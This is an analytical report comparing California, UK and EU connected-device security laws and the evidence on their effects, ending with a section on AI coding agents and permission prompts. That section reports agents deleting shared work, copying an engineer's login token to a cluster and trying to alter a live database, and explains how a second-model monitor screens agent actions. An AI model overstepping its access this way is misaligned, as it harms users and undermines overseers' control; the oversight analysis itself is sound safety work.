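Lawyers and trade writers have read the clause in two ways. Security Magazine's *California's 'Other' Game-Changer* called it a safe harbor, meaning a practice that protects a company from liability, and advised manufacturers to adopt one of the two methods. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Internet of Things Security Law* (2018) treated the methods as examples of reasonable security. The second reading looks better, because the clause is subject to all the requirements of the general duty. A camera with a unique password would probably still break the law if it streamed video to anyone who knew its address.

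SB-327 covers any object, not just consumer goods, that can connect to the internet directly or indirectly and has an internet or Bluetooth address. The security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed this breadth in *New IoT Security Regulations*. The law excludes devices that are already subject to federal security requirements and activities that health privacy laws regulate. Manufacturers are not responsible for outside software that owners add, and need not stop owners from modifying their devices.

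The definition of a manufacturer is narrower. A company that hires a factory to build a camera counts as one, but a company that only buys a finished camera and puts its own brand on it does not. For many cheap cameras, the duty therefore falls on a factory that may be abroad and have no office in California. Grant (2018) pointed out in *California IoT Security Law* that importers and shops do not have to check the devices they sell. A separate clause relieves online stores and marketplaces of any duty to check compliance, but it refers to buying or downloading "software or applications" and may cover only app stores. Either way, an online shop that sells cameras has no duty, because it does not manufacture them.

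Only the state's Attorney General and local government lawyers, such as district attorneys, may enforce SB-327. Owners whose cameras let strangers in cannot sue under it, and neither can a company like Dyn, though they keep any rights they have under other laws. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law* noted that the bill names no penalty, so prosecutors would probably have to rely on the remedies in more general state laws. In the seller's test from earlier, *P + L > C*, a manufacturer would struggle to estimate *L*, the liability it avoids by fixing the defect.

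Since January 2023, manufacturers have also been able to comply by using a labelling scheme that follows the criteria of NIST, the US standards agency, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.91.04*. Under the conditions in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the device must meet the scheme's baseline, pass a third-party test, inspection or certification, and carry the label. This optional route is the only part of California's rules that involves an outside check.

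### The UK's three requirements

The UK Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*, or PSTI Act, lets ministers set security requirements and puts duties on the companies that must meet them. The requirements, including those on passwords, are in the UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) rather than the Act. Both took effect on April 29, 2024.

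The three requirements come from the voluntary code of practice. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2023), the National Cyber Security Centre believed these guidelines would make the most fundamental difference. The memorandum also reports that in 2022 only 27 percent of manufacturers had a way for people to report security flaws.

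Each password must be unique to the individual device or set by the user. The manufacturer may not number passwords in sequence, as in "password1" and "password2", or base them on public information. It may base a password on a serial number only if it scrambles the number with a secret key, using a method that good cryptographers accept, so that nobody without the key can work out the password.

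The UK rule is stricter than California's password clause. A home camera whose password was its own serial number, like the video-conferencing unit that Cui and Stolfo found, would satisfy California's clause but break the UK rule.

The UK rule has some gaps of its own:

- The ban on guessable passwords covers only those the manufacturer sets. An owner may still choose "123456".
- The rule does not apply while a product is in its factory state, so a shared password may exist until set-up. That seems harmless if set-up forces a change. But a manufacturer might argue that a recorder that works as soon as someone plugs it in has never left its factory state. That reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, and a tribunal would probably reject it.
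- The rule does not require a product to have a password. Electrical Safety First's *PSTI* (2024), a guide for industry, gives the example of a stereo that has no password and takes its volume settings from an app. By the same logic, a camera with no login at all would pass, although it would be less secure than one with a shared password.

**Reporting flaws.** Manufacturers must publish at least one contact for security reports, and say when the person reporting will get an acknowledgement and updates. This information must be free, in English, and available without a request or personal details. This requirement would have helped the researchers who found the smartwatch flaw but could not reach the manufacturer. The requirement does not oblige manufacturers to fix the flaws people report.

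Manufacturers must publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, with an end date, in language that readers without technical knowledge can understand. They may extend the period later but not shorten it. A manufacturer that sells through its own website must show the period there as prominently as the product's main details. The rules set no minimum length, so a manufacturer could comply by promising one month of updates. Manufacturers need not publish a period for a product that cannot receive updates.

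The UK regime covers consumer products that connect to the internet or a network. It excludes desktop and laptop computers, along with tablets that have no mobile connection, unless the manufacturer designed them only for children under 14. The department reasoned that computer manufacturers had complicated supply chains and faced different threats. Medical devices, smart meters and electric vehicle chargers are also excluded because other UK security rules cover them. According to the UK Government's *Regulations* guidance page, cars and some other vehicles have been exempt since February 2025.

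### Who answers for a UK product

The PSTI Act counts any company that markets a product under its own name as a manufacturer, even if another company made it. This is the biggest practical difference from California, because the company named on the box is usually easier to find than the factory. The department expected the factory to have to comply too, but the Act's definition seems to include a factory only if it also markets the product under its own name.

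Every product must come with a statement of compliance, which may be digital. In it, the manufacturer identifies the product and batch, gives the update period, and declares that in its opinion it has met the requirements. A named person signs the statement. Nobody else has to test the product or approve the statement. The manufacturer must keep a copy for ten years, or for the update period if that is longer.

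Shops and importers may not sell a product without this statement, or one that they know or believe breaks the requirements. A shop does not have to test products, but if it becomes aware of a failure, it must contact the manufacturer and notify the regulator. If a fix looks unlikely, it must take all reasonable steps to keep the product off sale. Importers must also investigate possible failures themselves.

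In the UK, a shop could not sell a non-compliant product after the start date even if it had bought the product long before, as the law firm CMS explained in *Connected products security rules to require compliance on sale*. A company with a warehouse of cameras that shared a password could no longer sell them in the UK unless somebody changed the software and supplied the required statements. The rule does nothing about cameras already in people's homes.

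### Penalties and the regulator

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the UK regime for the department. It can order a company to comply or to stop supplying a product. The maximum penalty for one breach is £10 million or, for companies with worldwide revenue above £250 million, 4 percent of that revenue. OPSS may add up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues after the deadline for paying the fine.

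Actual fines are likely to be far smaller. A penalty has to be proportionate to the breach, and OPSS must consider the breach's effects and anything the company did to fix it. The company gets at least 28 days' notice and can appeal to a tribunal. An appeal suspends the penalty until the case ends. OPSS says it will be pragmatic and take into account how new the law is. The department also promised to consider the burden on small businesses.

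Even a modest fine could be enough to get this defect fixed, because the fix is cheap. Suppose a company sells 100,000 cameras in the UK. At the rough estimate of six pence each, removing the shared password would cost £6,000. A £100,000 fine would make the fix worthwhile if the company thought its chance of being fined was more than 6 percent. With the maximum fine of £10 million, the chance would only have to be more than one in 1,667.

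Those chances depend on how much OPSS can check. The department put the cost of enforcement at £5.86 million over ten years, or £586,000 a year. That is about two pence for each of the 26 million connected products that DCMS expected retailers to sell in 2023.

### The EU's secure default

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers both hardware and software. A manufacturer must assess the risks of its product and build in a level of security that fits them. Annex I lists properties that the product must have "where applicable". The first two, as reprinted in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), are that the product reaches the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with a "secure by default configuration". The guide at cyberresilienceact.eu gives one exception to the secure default, for a tailor-made product whose manufacturer and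 business customer have agreed otherwise.

A login that anyone can look up would be hard to defend under either requirement, even though the list does not mention passwords. The requirements could also apply to a firewall that is off by default, or to a camera whose video is public until the owner changes a setting. Of the three laws, this one comes closest to banning known defects in general.

The UK's password rule fits on a single page, but the EU act is so broad that it can be unclear what its words mean for a particular product. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on the act with examples and flowcharts. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance runs to more than 80 pages and is not binding, but expects regulators to use it to interpret the act consistently.

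The act's rules on the bodies that will assess products have applied since June 11, 2026, and manufacturers' reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026. The rest of the act, including the secure-default requirement, applies from December 11, 2027.

Manufacturers now have 24 hours to give a first warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe security incident has occurred. Faegre Drinker's *September 2026 EU Compliance Deadlines for Connected Product Manufacturers* defines an exploited flaw as one with reliable evidence that an attacker has used it, and notes that the duty covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that finds a botnet logging in to its old cameras with the factory password would probably have to report it within a day.

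The secure default requirement will not apply to those old cameras. The main rules cover a product already on the EU market before December 11, 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Shops in the EU can therefore sell off old stock, which the UK did not allow, and old cameras will remain in use for years after that.

A manufacturer that breaks the security or reporting requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for other breaches and for giving regulators misleading information.

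### Self-declaration or testing

The EU requires more proof of compliance than the UK. The Stack's *EU's GDPR-level Cyber Resilience Act comes into force* reports that outside bodies will assess high-risk products, while manufacturers of lower-risk ones can usually assess their own. Home routers and security cameras, the kinds of devices Mirai infected, are on the act's list of important products. Their manufacturers need an outside assessor unless they follow a recognised European standard that covers the requirements.

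A signed statement costs little and gives the regulator a named company to pursue. But a manufacturer can sign a false statement, either knowingly or by mistake. Mistakes are especially likely if it bought the software from a supplier and never looked for a second login. An outside test would catch more of these cases, but the cost would fall hardest on small firms and on products with a short life.

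A regulator can test for shared passwords itself by buying two units of the same model and comparing their passwords. If this costs £300 a model, including the cameras, and a full security assessment costs £10,000, the yearly UK enforcement budget would pay for about 1,950 comparisons or fewer than 60 assessments. Self-declaration is therefore a reasonable choice for the password ban, provided that somebody makes the comparisons. It is weaker for a duty as broad as the EU's, because a regulator would have to do far more work to show that a declaration was false.

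### The objection to naming one flaw

The security researcher Robert Graham criticized SB-327 in Errata Security's *California's bad IoT law* (2018), while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. He called it superficial because it was based on a misunderstanding of the attack that had prompted it. A device may have separate logins for its web page, for Telnet and for engineers. Graham wrote that most of the devices Mirai could infect did make owners create a new password for the web page, and so would have met the bill's terms, but were vulnerable through their Telnet logins.

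Graham gave no figures for "most", but the point is sound. Brian Karas had described the same split between web and Telnet passwords on many cameras. Whether such a camera would comply with SB-327 is less clear than Graham suggested. The password clause requires a new login before anyone gets access to the device, and an open Telnet login gives access without one. The general duty to protect against unauthorised access also applies. A prosecutor would have a decent case, though the manufacturer would have arguments too.

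The UK's wording largely removes the problem because it covers passwords in the product's hardware and its pre-installed software. A shared Telnet password therefore breaks the rule, however good the web login is. Finding that password in one unit takes a technician, who can then easily try it on another.

Graham also argued that security improves when manufacturers remove insecure features, such as unnecessary open connections, but that laws push them to add features. He thought the word "reasonable" would make this worse because no company could know in advance what it meant. Attackers change their methods, every flaw looks obvious in hindsight, and a jury might decide that a camera should have antivirus software. One reader commented on the post that the word was deliberately vague, so that manufacturers would have to keep up as security improved. Endless lawsuits are less likely than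 Graham feared, since only public lawyers can bring a case.

Graham also questioned how much the law could achieve. Most of the devices in the Mirai botnet were outside the United States, and SB-327 applies only to devices sold in California. Its effect elsewhere depends on whether manufacturers change their products worldwide to suit one state. Graham also expected the danger to fade because most new devices would sit behind home routers that block incoming connections. The Japanese scanning service's results partly support him, since it warned only about 0.5 percent of its users about a vulnerable or infected device. But even a small share of billions of devices is enough for a botnet.

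Graham thought a law requiring companies to have a programme for receiving reports of flaws would do far more good. The UK adopted a version of this idea alongside its password ban, requiring companies to publish a contact for such reports.

### What a narrow rule is good for

Graham criticised SB-327 both for focusing on one flaw and for being too vague, and the law does combine a named example with an open-ended duty. Manufacturers who follow the advice to stay within the safe harbor will probably treat the example as the whole law. The general duty then adds little unless a prosecutor is willing to test it.

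The main reply to the charge that such rules are superficial is that a narrow rule costs little to follow and check. A manufacturer can tell without a consultant whether its cameras share a password, a shop can understand a warning about a shared password, and a tribunal does not have to weigh competing experts. These advantages matter most for small manufacturers with no security staff, which pledges and customer pressure also seem to reach least.

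A manufacturer could meet all three UK requirements, including publishing a contact and an end date for updates, and still sell a product full of software flaws like the one that later versions of Mirai exploited. The EU's general duty covers those flaws, but applying it would require an expert to judge the risks of each product.

Governments have mostly started with narrow rules. Australia's minimum standard is another example, and it now covers home batteries, according to *Australia's home batteries are now a cybersecurity compliance issue* (Tarre, 2026). Since December 2025, the UK has treated products with the first level of Japan's JC-STAR label, or any level of Singapore's label, as meeting all three of its requirements.

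UK ministers can also add security requirements by regulation, without a new act, if both Houses of Parliament approve. Ten of the original 13 guidelines are still voluntary. Adding requirements this way would suit defects that are easy to describe, such as a remote login service that is open on delivery. It would work less well for settings where the safe choice depends on what the product does and who is using it.

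## What changed after the password bans

The UK has the best evidence on what a password ban does, because researchers were counting defects there before the rules began in April 2024 and a regulator has inspected products since. California's law is four years older, but there is little evidence of its effect because manufacturers don't have to prove that they comply and no agency is responsible for testing their products. The EU's requirement for secure defaults does not apply until December 2027. The British evidence also has gaps, and the largest is on passwords.

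### Default passwords before the UK law

The highest estimate comes from the Which? tests of 2019 to 2021, which found default passwords in 25 of 253 products, or 9.9 percent. DCMS printed it beside a lower figure from a 2019 review of product manuals, which found default passwords in at least 4.7 percent of a sample of 270 devices.

The 4.7 percent figure cannot be based on 270 devices, because 12 devices would be 4.4 percent and 13 would be 4.8 percent. The other figures that DCMS took from the review suggest that the base was about 170.

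This also explains why the percentages DCMS took from the review add up to more than 130. Besides the 4.7 percent, DCMS reported that 78 percent of devices made owners create a login and that 48 percent were impossible to classify. If the 78 percent is also a share of the 170, about 133 devices required a new login and 29 had manuals that were unclear on the point. Adding the 100 devices without manuals gives 129 out of 270, which is 48 percent.

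On that reading, the review found default passwords in eight devices, about 6 percent of the 140 or so it could classify. All the devices came from one retailer. The true share was probably higher, because the method catches a default password only if the manufacturer prints it in the manual. It seems safe to say that between 5 and 10 percent of mainstream products had the defect a few years before the law.

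Researchers working for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology questioned manufacturers between November 2023 and April 2024 for the department's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), the last measurement before the law took effect. It counted companies rather than products. Seventeen of 33 manufacturers said that all their products already met the new password rule, and six said the rule was not relevant to them. The researchers also checked public information on 70 companies and judged that 32 (46 percent) complied at least in part.

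These results look much worse than the Which? tests, but they use a stricter standard. A company with 20 safe models and one old camera would fail, as would one that numbered its passwords in sequence. But only 33 of the 394 manufacturers on the researchers' list took part, and some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting a breach, so the companies that answered were probably better than average.

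Nobody seems to have published a count of default passwords on products sold since the law began. The closest evidence is from van Harten and colleagues, who found none on six bestselling devices, an encouraging result from a very small sample. Repeating the Which? tests on new products would settle the matter fairly cheaply. Until then, the figures show at most that the ban had a modest number of default passwords left to remove among well-known brands, and an unknown number among the obscure brands that all three studies mostly missed.

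### Eight years of counting disclosure policies

Better figures exist for another of the UK's three requirements, a published way to report security flaws. Since 2018 the security company Copper Horse has counted how many makers of connected devices have one, known as a vulnerability disclosure policy. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports the eighth count. It treats a missing policy as a warning about the rest of a company's security, because a policy is one of the few things an outsider can check.

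| Year | Makers with a policy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | |
| 2019 | 13.3% | +3.6 |
| 2020 | 18.9% | +5.6 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | +2.7 |
| 2022 | 27.1% | +5.5 |
| 2023 | 24.0% | −3.1 |
| 2024 | 35.6% | +11.6 |
| 2025 | 40.5% | +4.9 |

The UK law does not appear to have sped up the increase, although the biggest jump came in the year it took effect. The share rose by about 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022 and by about 4.5 points a year between 2022 and 2025. Extending the earlier trend to 2025 gives 40.2 percent, almost exactly what Copper Horse found. Panesar and colleagues had expected the new rules to speed things up and were disappointed.

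That comparison is a little unfair to the law, because the sample changed. Copper Horse builds its list from the bestsellers at popular retailers around the world, and in 2023 it expanded the list considerably. The added firms were less likely to have a policy, which explains the dip that year. Copper Horse's forecast for 2025 was just under 40 percent in 2022, but under 35 percent in 2023, when it used the larger list. The 2025 result shows no gain from the law when compared with the first forecast, but compared with the second, something after 2023 added more than five points, or roughly 27 of the 491 manufacturers.

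The list also changes every year as companies come and go. It is possible to work out how much this mattered between 2024 and 2025, if none of the 35 companies that dropped out had a policy. (The published counts of companies that gained or lost one imply this, give or take one company.)

| | With a policy | Makers on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 list | 163 | 458 | 35.6% |
| After 35 makers left | 163 | 423 | 38.5% |
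| After changes among the makers that stayed | 183 | 423 | 43.3% |
| After 68 makers joined | 199 | 491 | 40.5% |

The departures and arrivals nearly cancel out, so the 4.9-point rise reflects improvement by companies on the list in both years. Only 16 of the 68 newcomers had a policy. If new brands keep entering the market at that rate, the share with a policy will rise slowly no matter how much established brands improve.

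### Whether the law caused the rise

The best evidence that the UK law had some effect is that more manufacturers' policies say when a person who reports a flaw will hear back. The law requires this timeline, which a company writing a policy for its own reasons might well leave out. Copper Horse found that the share of manufacturers with both a policy and a timeline more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to 21 percent, and reached 27.7 percent in 2025.

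Of the 24 companies that first adopted a policy in 2025, 20 included a timeline, compared with about 60 percent of all the policies in place the year before. Ten more companies added a timeline to a policy they already had. Some of the new policies cite the UK law by name, and some are in the legal section of the company's website, where a security researcher would be unlikely to look first.

The law's effect is hard to separate from other influences. A European technical standard published in 2020 also calls for disclosure policies, the EU act will require them, and Australia's rules have required them since March 2026. Manufacturers that sell worldwide may have been preparing for all of these. Part of the rise before 2024 may also have been an early response to the UK law. The government had named disclosure policies as a priority in its 2018 code, and 30 of the 33 manufacturers in the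 DSIT survey knew that UK regulation existed.

In 2025, the share of makers with a policy rose from 39.8 to 46.5 percent among those based in Europe and from 37.6 to 45.2 percent in North America, but only from 34.0 to 34.5 percent in Asia. About a quarter of the connected products that DSIT's researchers found on the UK market came from Chinese companies. If the law had worked equally well on everyone who sells in Britain, the share in Asia should have risen more.

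Panesar and colleagues found that 44 of 48 makers of connected equipment for businesses had a disclosure policy, although the UK's consumer law does not cover that market. This counts against the claim that only regulation brings such changes. Business customers, unlike a household buying a doorbell, can demand a security contact before they sign.

The UK law probably caused most of the growth in security-reporting policies that include a timeline, and a smaller part of the growth in such policies overall. It is unclear how much safer this has made anyone, because a policy only helps if somebody reads the reports. Weber, a barbecue maker that seems to have adopted its policy because of the law, dealt with only 33 percent of reports within the times recommended by HackerOne, which handles them. The figure for the fitness company Peloton was 11 percent. Tefal printed a web address for security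 reports in its product manuals, but by 2025 the address no longer worked.

### What the shops stock

Copper Horse also checks the most popular brands of connected devices at particular retailers. British retailers did not improve faster than others, even though the UK law places legal duties on shops.

| Retailers | Brands with a policy, 2024 | Brands with a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK (6) | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
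| Rest of Europe (5) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| United States (3) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

British retailers are still ahead, but the American ones improved by 32 points without a comparable federal law. Much of that improvement may come from a change in sampling. In 2025 Copper Horse looked at no more than 15 brands per shop, down from 29 at Walmart and 23 at Best Buy the year before. Cutting the list to the top 15 removes less popular brands, which are less likely to have a policy.

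Amazon UK, Currys, John Lewis and Argos each had 15 brands in both years, which makes them a cleaner comparison. Across the four retailers, the number of brands with a policy rose from 44 to 54 out of 60. Currys, John Lewis and Argos each reached 15 out of 15, which fits the idea that a big retailer with a legal duty will press its suppliers or drop them. But Best Buy sells the same multinational brands, so a policy that a company wrote for the UK would raise the American figure as well, and the comparison between countries cannot show what would have happened without the British law.

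The shops also look far better than manufacturers as a group, fewer than half of which have a policy. Copper Horse counts every manufacturer once, however much it sells. Most sales probably go to brands that comply, and the problem increasingly lies with the many small ones. Some of these are barely companies. In Walmart's online shop, the researchers found a vehicle tracker with no brand name and another device whose supposed maker sells trousers.

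Amazon UK scored lowest of the 14 retailers in 2025, when nine of the 15 brands there had a policy. Unlike Currys or Argos, it also lets outside sellers offer their own goods.

### The marketplace gap

In the law's first two days, the consumer group Which? searched three marketplaces for wireless cameras and smart doorbells. It checked up to the first 50 new products from each search against the rule on stating how long updates will last. According to *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*, 248 of 282 listings appeared to break this rule.

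| Marketplace | Listings checked | Apparently breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 68 |
| eBay | 100 | 98 |
| Temu | 82 | 82 |

Most of these products had no real brand and so no website on which to publish anything. One of the few names attached to them was "passion-fruit-4u". The only two compliant listings on eBay were doorbells from Ring, which Amazon owns. The average wireless camera on Temu cost £15.50.

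Two days is a short time, and some sellers may have caught up since. The check also did not directly cover passwords. But a seller that nobody can identify is unlikely to be careful about passwords either, and the reason these products stayed on sale remains. The law puts duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, and a website that only hosts other people's listings is none of these. Which? had asked the government to extend the definition of a distributor to cover such sites, and the government refused.

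eBay's answers show what difference this made. In 2021 it told Which? that it would remove listings that broke any new rules. In 2024, when Which? showed it the results, it replied that the duty to publish an update period belonged to the manufacturer and that eBay was not responsible. Which? could still find thousands of unbranded smart products there afterwards. Temu took a different line and said that it would list smart products only from sellers who proved that they complied, though Which? did not report whether it kept to this.

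The gap matters because it affects so much of the trade. DSIT's researchers found 88 percent of brands on third-party online marketplaces, compared with 45 percent in physical shops run by other companies. A manufacturer in Shenzhen has, in principle, the same duties as one in Slough, but somebody has to find it to enforce them, and the law doesn't require the marketplace to help, even though it is the one company that knows how to reach the seller.

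Ministers have since moved to close such gaps for product safety in general. An act passed in July 2025 gives them new powers over online sales, and they opened consultations on the details at the end of March 2026. OPSS says the aim is to hold marketplaces to the same safety standards as ordinary shops. It is not yet clear whether the new duties will cover the security of connected devices, which has its own law.

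### Many failures, no fines

Established brands also did badly at first. SafeShark, which sells testing for connected products, checked 124 of them in one day just after the deadline, and 92 (74 percent) failed. Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reports that only 41 percent of the manufacturers' websites explained how to report a flaw, and about a quarter of the product pages gave an end date for updates.

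SafeShark had an interest in finding failures, since companies that fail need its services, but the regulator's result was nearly the same. In the law's first year, OPSS (2025) assessed 82 connected products and found some degree of non-compliance in 75 percent of those the law covered. It also checked the disclosure policies of 152 manufacturers and had to advise more than half of the companies on what the law required.

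A 2024 Which? survey of 128 brands had somewhat more favorable results. Which? judged that 76 of them, or 59 percent, had a clear published period for updates. Another 18 percent had an unclear policy and 23 percent had none, according to STV News' *Big tech brands selling customers short on security*. Some of the compliant periods were very short. Beko promised one year of updates for a tumble dryer, while Bosch and Miele promised ten.

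None of these figures measures how many products failed because of their passwords. Missing web pages and paperwork account for most of the failures described in the sources, and a camera with a good password can still fail because a date is missing from a website. The manufacturers that DSIT's researchers interviewed found the security requirements simple to meet, except the one on update periods, so passwords were probably the smallest part of the problem.

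In its second year OPSS completed more than 100 product assessments and checked more than 200 disclosure policies. It wrote that the work had produced "a clearer baseline of compliance", but it published neither that baseline nor a failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 75 percent has fallen.

OPSS publishes its formal enforcement actions, and it lists none under the connected-product law from October 2024 to March 2026. The actions it lists concern glass, stoves, toys and imported timber in the first six months; glass, plywood, toys and bottles that feed babies unattended in the next six; and a network cable, fire doors, toys and foaming soap in the last six.

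OPSS wrote to companies that failed, reminded them of their duties and promised to check on them again. It describes the second year as building evidence for future enforcement. It had said it would take this approach while the law was new.

The regulator can be tougher when it chooses. Over a similar period it made unannounced visits to 28 manufacturers of toughened glass, all of which at first failed to produce proper paperwork, and it served nine notices banning sales. By the time it reported, the industry had completed 88 percent of the required corrections. Glass that shatters over a pavement is a more urgent danger than a missing web page, but the case suggests that a whole industry can respond quickly when a regulator uses its powers.

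Even a modest fine would cost a company more than removing a shared password, but this only matters to a company that thinks it might be fined. OPSS checks enough products that a popular brand can expect an inspection eventually. So far, the usual result of failing one has been a letter. Big brands may comply anyway because retailers and reporters notice when they don't, while sellers without a reputation to protect have had little reason to comply.

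### Where the attacks went

Fewer default passwords would not necessarily mean fewer hijacked devices. Antonakakis and colleagues had predicted that attackers would turn to software flaws once passwords improved, and many did within a few years. In 2018 malware called VPNFilter infected more than 500,000 routers and other devices in homes and small businesses. DCMS lists it among the botnets that criminals and governments built by exploiting unpatched flaws. In 2020 the security company Trend Micro described a version of Mirai that used nine software flaws, one of which had been publicly known since 2013.

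However, attackers seem to have added new methods without giving up on passwords. According to DSIT, the security company Kaspersky saw attacks on connected devices double between 2020 and 2021, and named weak passwords and flaws in network services as the two most common ways in. A ban on shared passwords closes the first route, but the UK's other requirements help with the second only if manufacturers fix the flaws that people report to them.

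Counts of infected devices are too crude to show whether any law has helped. The security company GreyNoise had seen Mirai activity from about 4.5 million internet addresses by 2021. DCMS cites this figure and concludes that it is many times the number of devices in the attack on Dyn. But a count of addresses can greatly overstate the number of devices, as it did for the original Mirai.

Just over 40,000 of the 4.5 million addresses in the GreyNoise data, or about 0.9 percent, were in the UK. Even if the British ban had secured every device in the country overnight, a botnet like Mirai would hardly have shrunk. A country's own law therefore mostly protects its device owners, rather than botnet targets such as Dyn. Like California's law, the British ban can do much about botnets only if manufacturers also change the products they sell elsewhere. Some do, because keeping two versions of a camera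 costs money.

### Old devices still in use

All the laws apply to products at the point of sale, but connected devices stay in use long afterwards. Sasaki and colleagues could identify the model of the risky device for 283 users of the Japanese scanning service. They counted 106 models, mostly routers and network storage drives, and the manufacturers had stopped supporting 42 of them. Those 42 had gone on sale between 2007 and 2016, and the oldest were Panasonic cameras.

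The service could not measure how many of these devices still had their factory passwords, because the researchers never tried to log in, for ethical reasons. They instead flagged any device whose model had a known default password. They found that owners often succeeded in dealing with devices that had lost support, perhaps by replacing them, but seldom with devices that exposed Telnet, as those infected by Mirai had.

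In a 2019 survey that DCMS cites, people most often gave unwanted connected products to a friend or relative, kept them at home, or sold them, and least often threw them out. A camera with a shared password can therefore pass through several homes, and the UK law does not cover second-hand sales.

A ban on new sales can work slowly. Suppose products last seven years, about the average for a smart TV, and sales are steady. If the UK's ban had worked perfectly from its first day, about 63 percent of the products in use in December 2026 would still have been sold before it. For washing machines, which last about 11 years, the figure would be 76 percent. The EU's rules will have less effect at first, because they let shops sell off old stock.

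Only a small share of those older products had a default password, so the share at risk is much smaller than these percentages. But the remaining vulnerable devices are the hardest to fix. Their manufacturers may have stopped issuing updates or gone out of business, and a new law cannot make a company repair a product it no longer supports. In 2019 the security firm F-Secure found a smart lock that attackers could pick electronically. The manufacturer had no way to update it, so owners could only replace the lock.

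## AI agents and the cost of asking permission

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools, such as running commands or sending messages. It can do harm without any attacker, whereas a camera with a poor default setting does little harm until an attacker finds it. Coding agents, for example, read and edit a project's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of mistakes by its own agents. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one agent deleted shared work after misreading an instruction, another copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter a live database.

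The usual safeguard is the permission prompt, in which an AI agent asks its user for approval before it takes an action. These prompts interrupt a programmer all day, whereas a secure default on a camera inconveniences its owner only once, at set-up.

### Four ways to set the default

The maker of an agent can choose among these settings:

- **Ask before every action that changes something.** Nothing happens without the user's agreement, but the user has to stay at the screen.
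- **Ask only about some actions.** The agent may read files freely, for example, but must ask before it deletes any. A sandbox, a sealed-off space where the agent cannot reach anything important, also reduces the need to ask.
- **Let a second AI model decide.** It checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous.
- **Never ask.** The agent does whatever it judges useful.

Anthropic has offered all four in its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, it originally asked before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this a safe default but admitted that nobody could start a large task and walk away. Users could instead turn off every check with an option whose name includes "dangerously skip permissions".

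In March 2026 Anthropic added an auto mode to Claude Code that has a second model approve or block actions. At first it was available only on Team plans and required an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), large companies and people who reach Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in, to give administrators time to review the change. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

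In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without a check, because the programmer can review and undo the edits. The second model checks other actions, such as most commands. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

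Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar Auto-review mode. It also has a Full Access mode, which Anthropic treats as the counterpart of skipping permissions.

### What tired users catch

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts; its earlier figure was 93 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because nearly all the actions an agent proposes are harmless, and a user who read every prompt closely would approve nearly all of them too.

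In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 percent).

Testers refused only six dangerous commands that the second model would have allowed, while the model blocked 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The remaining 110 dangerous commands got past both.

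These testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they probably took less care than a programmer would with an employer's database. But low stakes do not explain why they refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, since the stakes stayed the same. Anthropic, which designed the study, also had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts.

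### The minutes lost and the harm prevented

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions over several months, and one of them would do serious damage. A user who takes ten seconds to read each prompt properly catches the harmful action 90 percent of the time. A tired user who clicks through each prompt in two seconds catches it 5 percent of the time, as in the experiment.

A second model stops 89 percent of harmful actions. It also flags 0.4 percent of harmless ones, the rate Anthropic measured on its own employees' work. The maker can let the model block every action it flags or have it ask the user about each one. If it asks, the user gets about 41 questions, spends a minute on each and judges them as well as the careful reader does.

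| Setting | User's time | Chance of stopping the harmful action | Time per harmful action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time, user reads | 28 hours | 90% | 31 hours |
| Ask every time, user clicks through | 5.6 hours | 5% | 111 hours |
| Second model blocks | Almost none | 89% | Almost none |
| Second model flags, user decides | 41 minutes | 80% | 51 minutes |
| Never ask | None | 0% | – |

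The tired user spends a fifth of the careful reader's time and gets an eighteenth of the protection. Careful reading is worthwhile only if the harmful action would take more than about 31 hours to fix, as a deleted customer database would but an overwritten draft would not. If harmful actions were half as common, the times in the last column would roughly double, but the settings would stay in the same order.

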